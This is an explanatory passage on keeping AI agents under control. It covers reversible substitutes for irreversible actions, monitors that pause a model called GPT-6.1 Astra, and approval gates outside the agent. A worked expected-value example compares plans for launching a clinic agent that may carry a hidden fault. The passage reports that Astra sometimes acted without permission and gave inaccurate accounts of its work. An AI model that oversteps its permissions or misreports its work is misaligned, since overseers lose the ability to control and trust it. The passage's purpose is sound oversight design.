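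Many irreversible actions have a reversible substitute. An agent can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days, hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or prepare a payment for someone else to release. The remaining irreversible actions should be few, such as permanent deletion, publication, large payments and changes to the agent's own permissions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and ten are irreversible, a person would need more than eight hours to check every action for 30 seconds, but only half an hour to spend three minutes on each irreversible one.

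OpenAI uses automatic monitors that pause Astra's task when they detect a possibly unauthorised action. ChatGPT users may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. For outside developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected an action.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its work, so a company should not rely on an agent to ask for permission. Instead, separate software that controls the passwords and payment systems should block actions that need approval until someone approves them. The approver should see the action itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

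People also stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. If reviewers approve 99.9% of requests within two seconds each, they are probably not reading them. The company can check by occasionally inserting a request that reviewers ought to refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has built Heron, an agent that keeps records and pays bills for medical clinics. Heron will be useful for 24 months and, in full use, will bring $10 million a month in benefits. But there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that makes it delete records or send patients' files to strangers, in which case full use causes a net loss of $200 million a month. These figures include the gains and losses to everyone, including patients.

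The company considers four plans:

- **Publish the weights now.** Nobody can recall the model, so a fault does damage for all 24 months.
- **Wait.** The company tests Heron for six months and publishes the weights if it finds nothing. The tests catch 80% of real faults and raise no false alarms.
- **Host Heron for every clinic at once.** It takes three months to discover a fault and withdraw the system.
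- **Host Heron in stages.** It serves 5% of clinics in the first month, 20% in the second and all of them afterwards. Staff check every irreversible action in the first two months, and one unauthorised deletion or disclosure halts the launch. Each of these two stages has a 50% chance of revealing a fault by the end of the month. A fault that slips past both takes three months to discover and withdraw in full use.

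| Plan | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 240 | −4,800 | −264 |
| Wait, then publish | 180 | −720 | 90 |
| Host for everyone at once | 240 | −600 | 156 |
| Host in stages | 222.5 | −180 | 182 |

The figures for a harmful Heron are averages of the outcomes when the company does and doesn't find the fault in time. Staged hosting is the best plan. Testing for six months before hosting Heron would be worth at most 150, because the clinics would lose six months of benefits to prevent damage that the stages already limit.

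The table leaves out the cost of staying able to withdraw Heron, such as monitoring, drills and a working fallback. The company should spend at most $92 million on this over the 24 months, because hosting Heron in stages is worth $182 million and the best plan that gives up control, waiting and then publishing, is worth $90 million. At most $26 million of that should go on checks needed only for the stages, because hosting Heron for everyone at once would already be worth $156 million. If the chance of a fault were below 4%, the company should host Heron for everyone at once, since the delay from the stages would cost more than it saved.

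All of this depends on whether the company would withdraw Heron. If clinics came to rely on it so heavily that nobody would switch it off after the full launch, a fault that went undetected in both stages would do damage for 22 months instead of three. The staged plan would then be worth 87, slightly less than waiting. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that withdrawal would fail in this way lowers the $92 million limit by $9.5 million.
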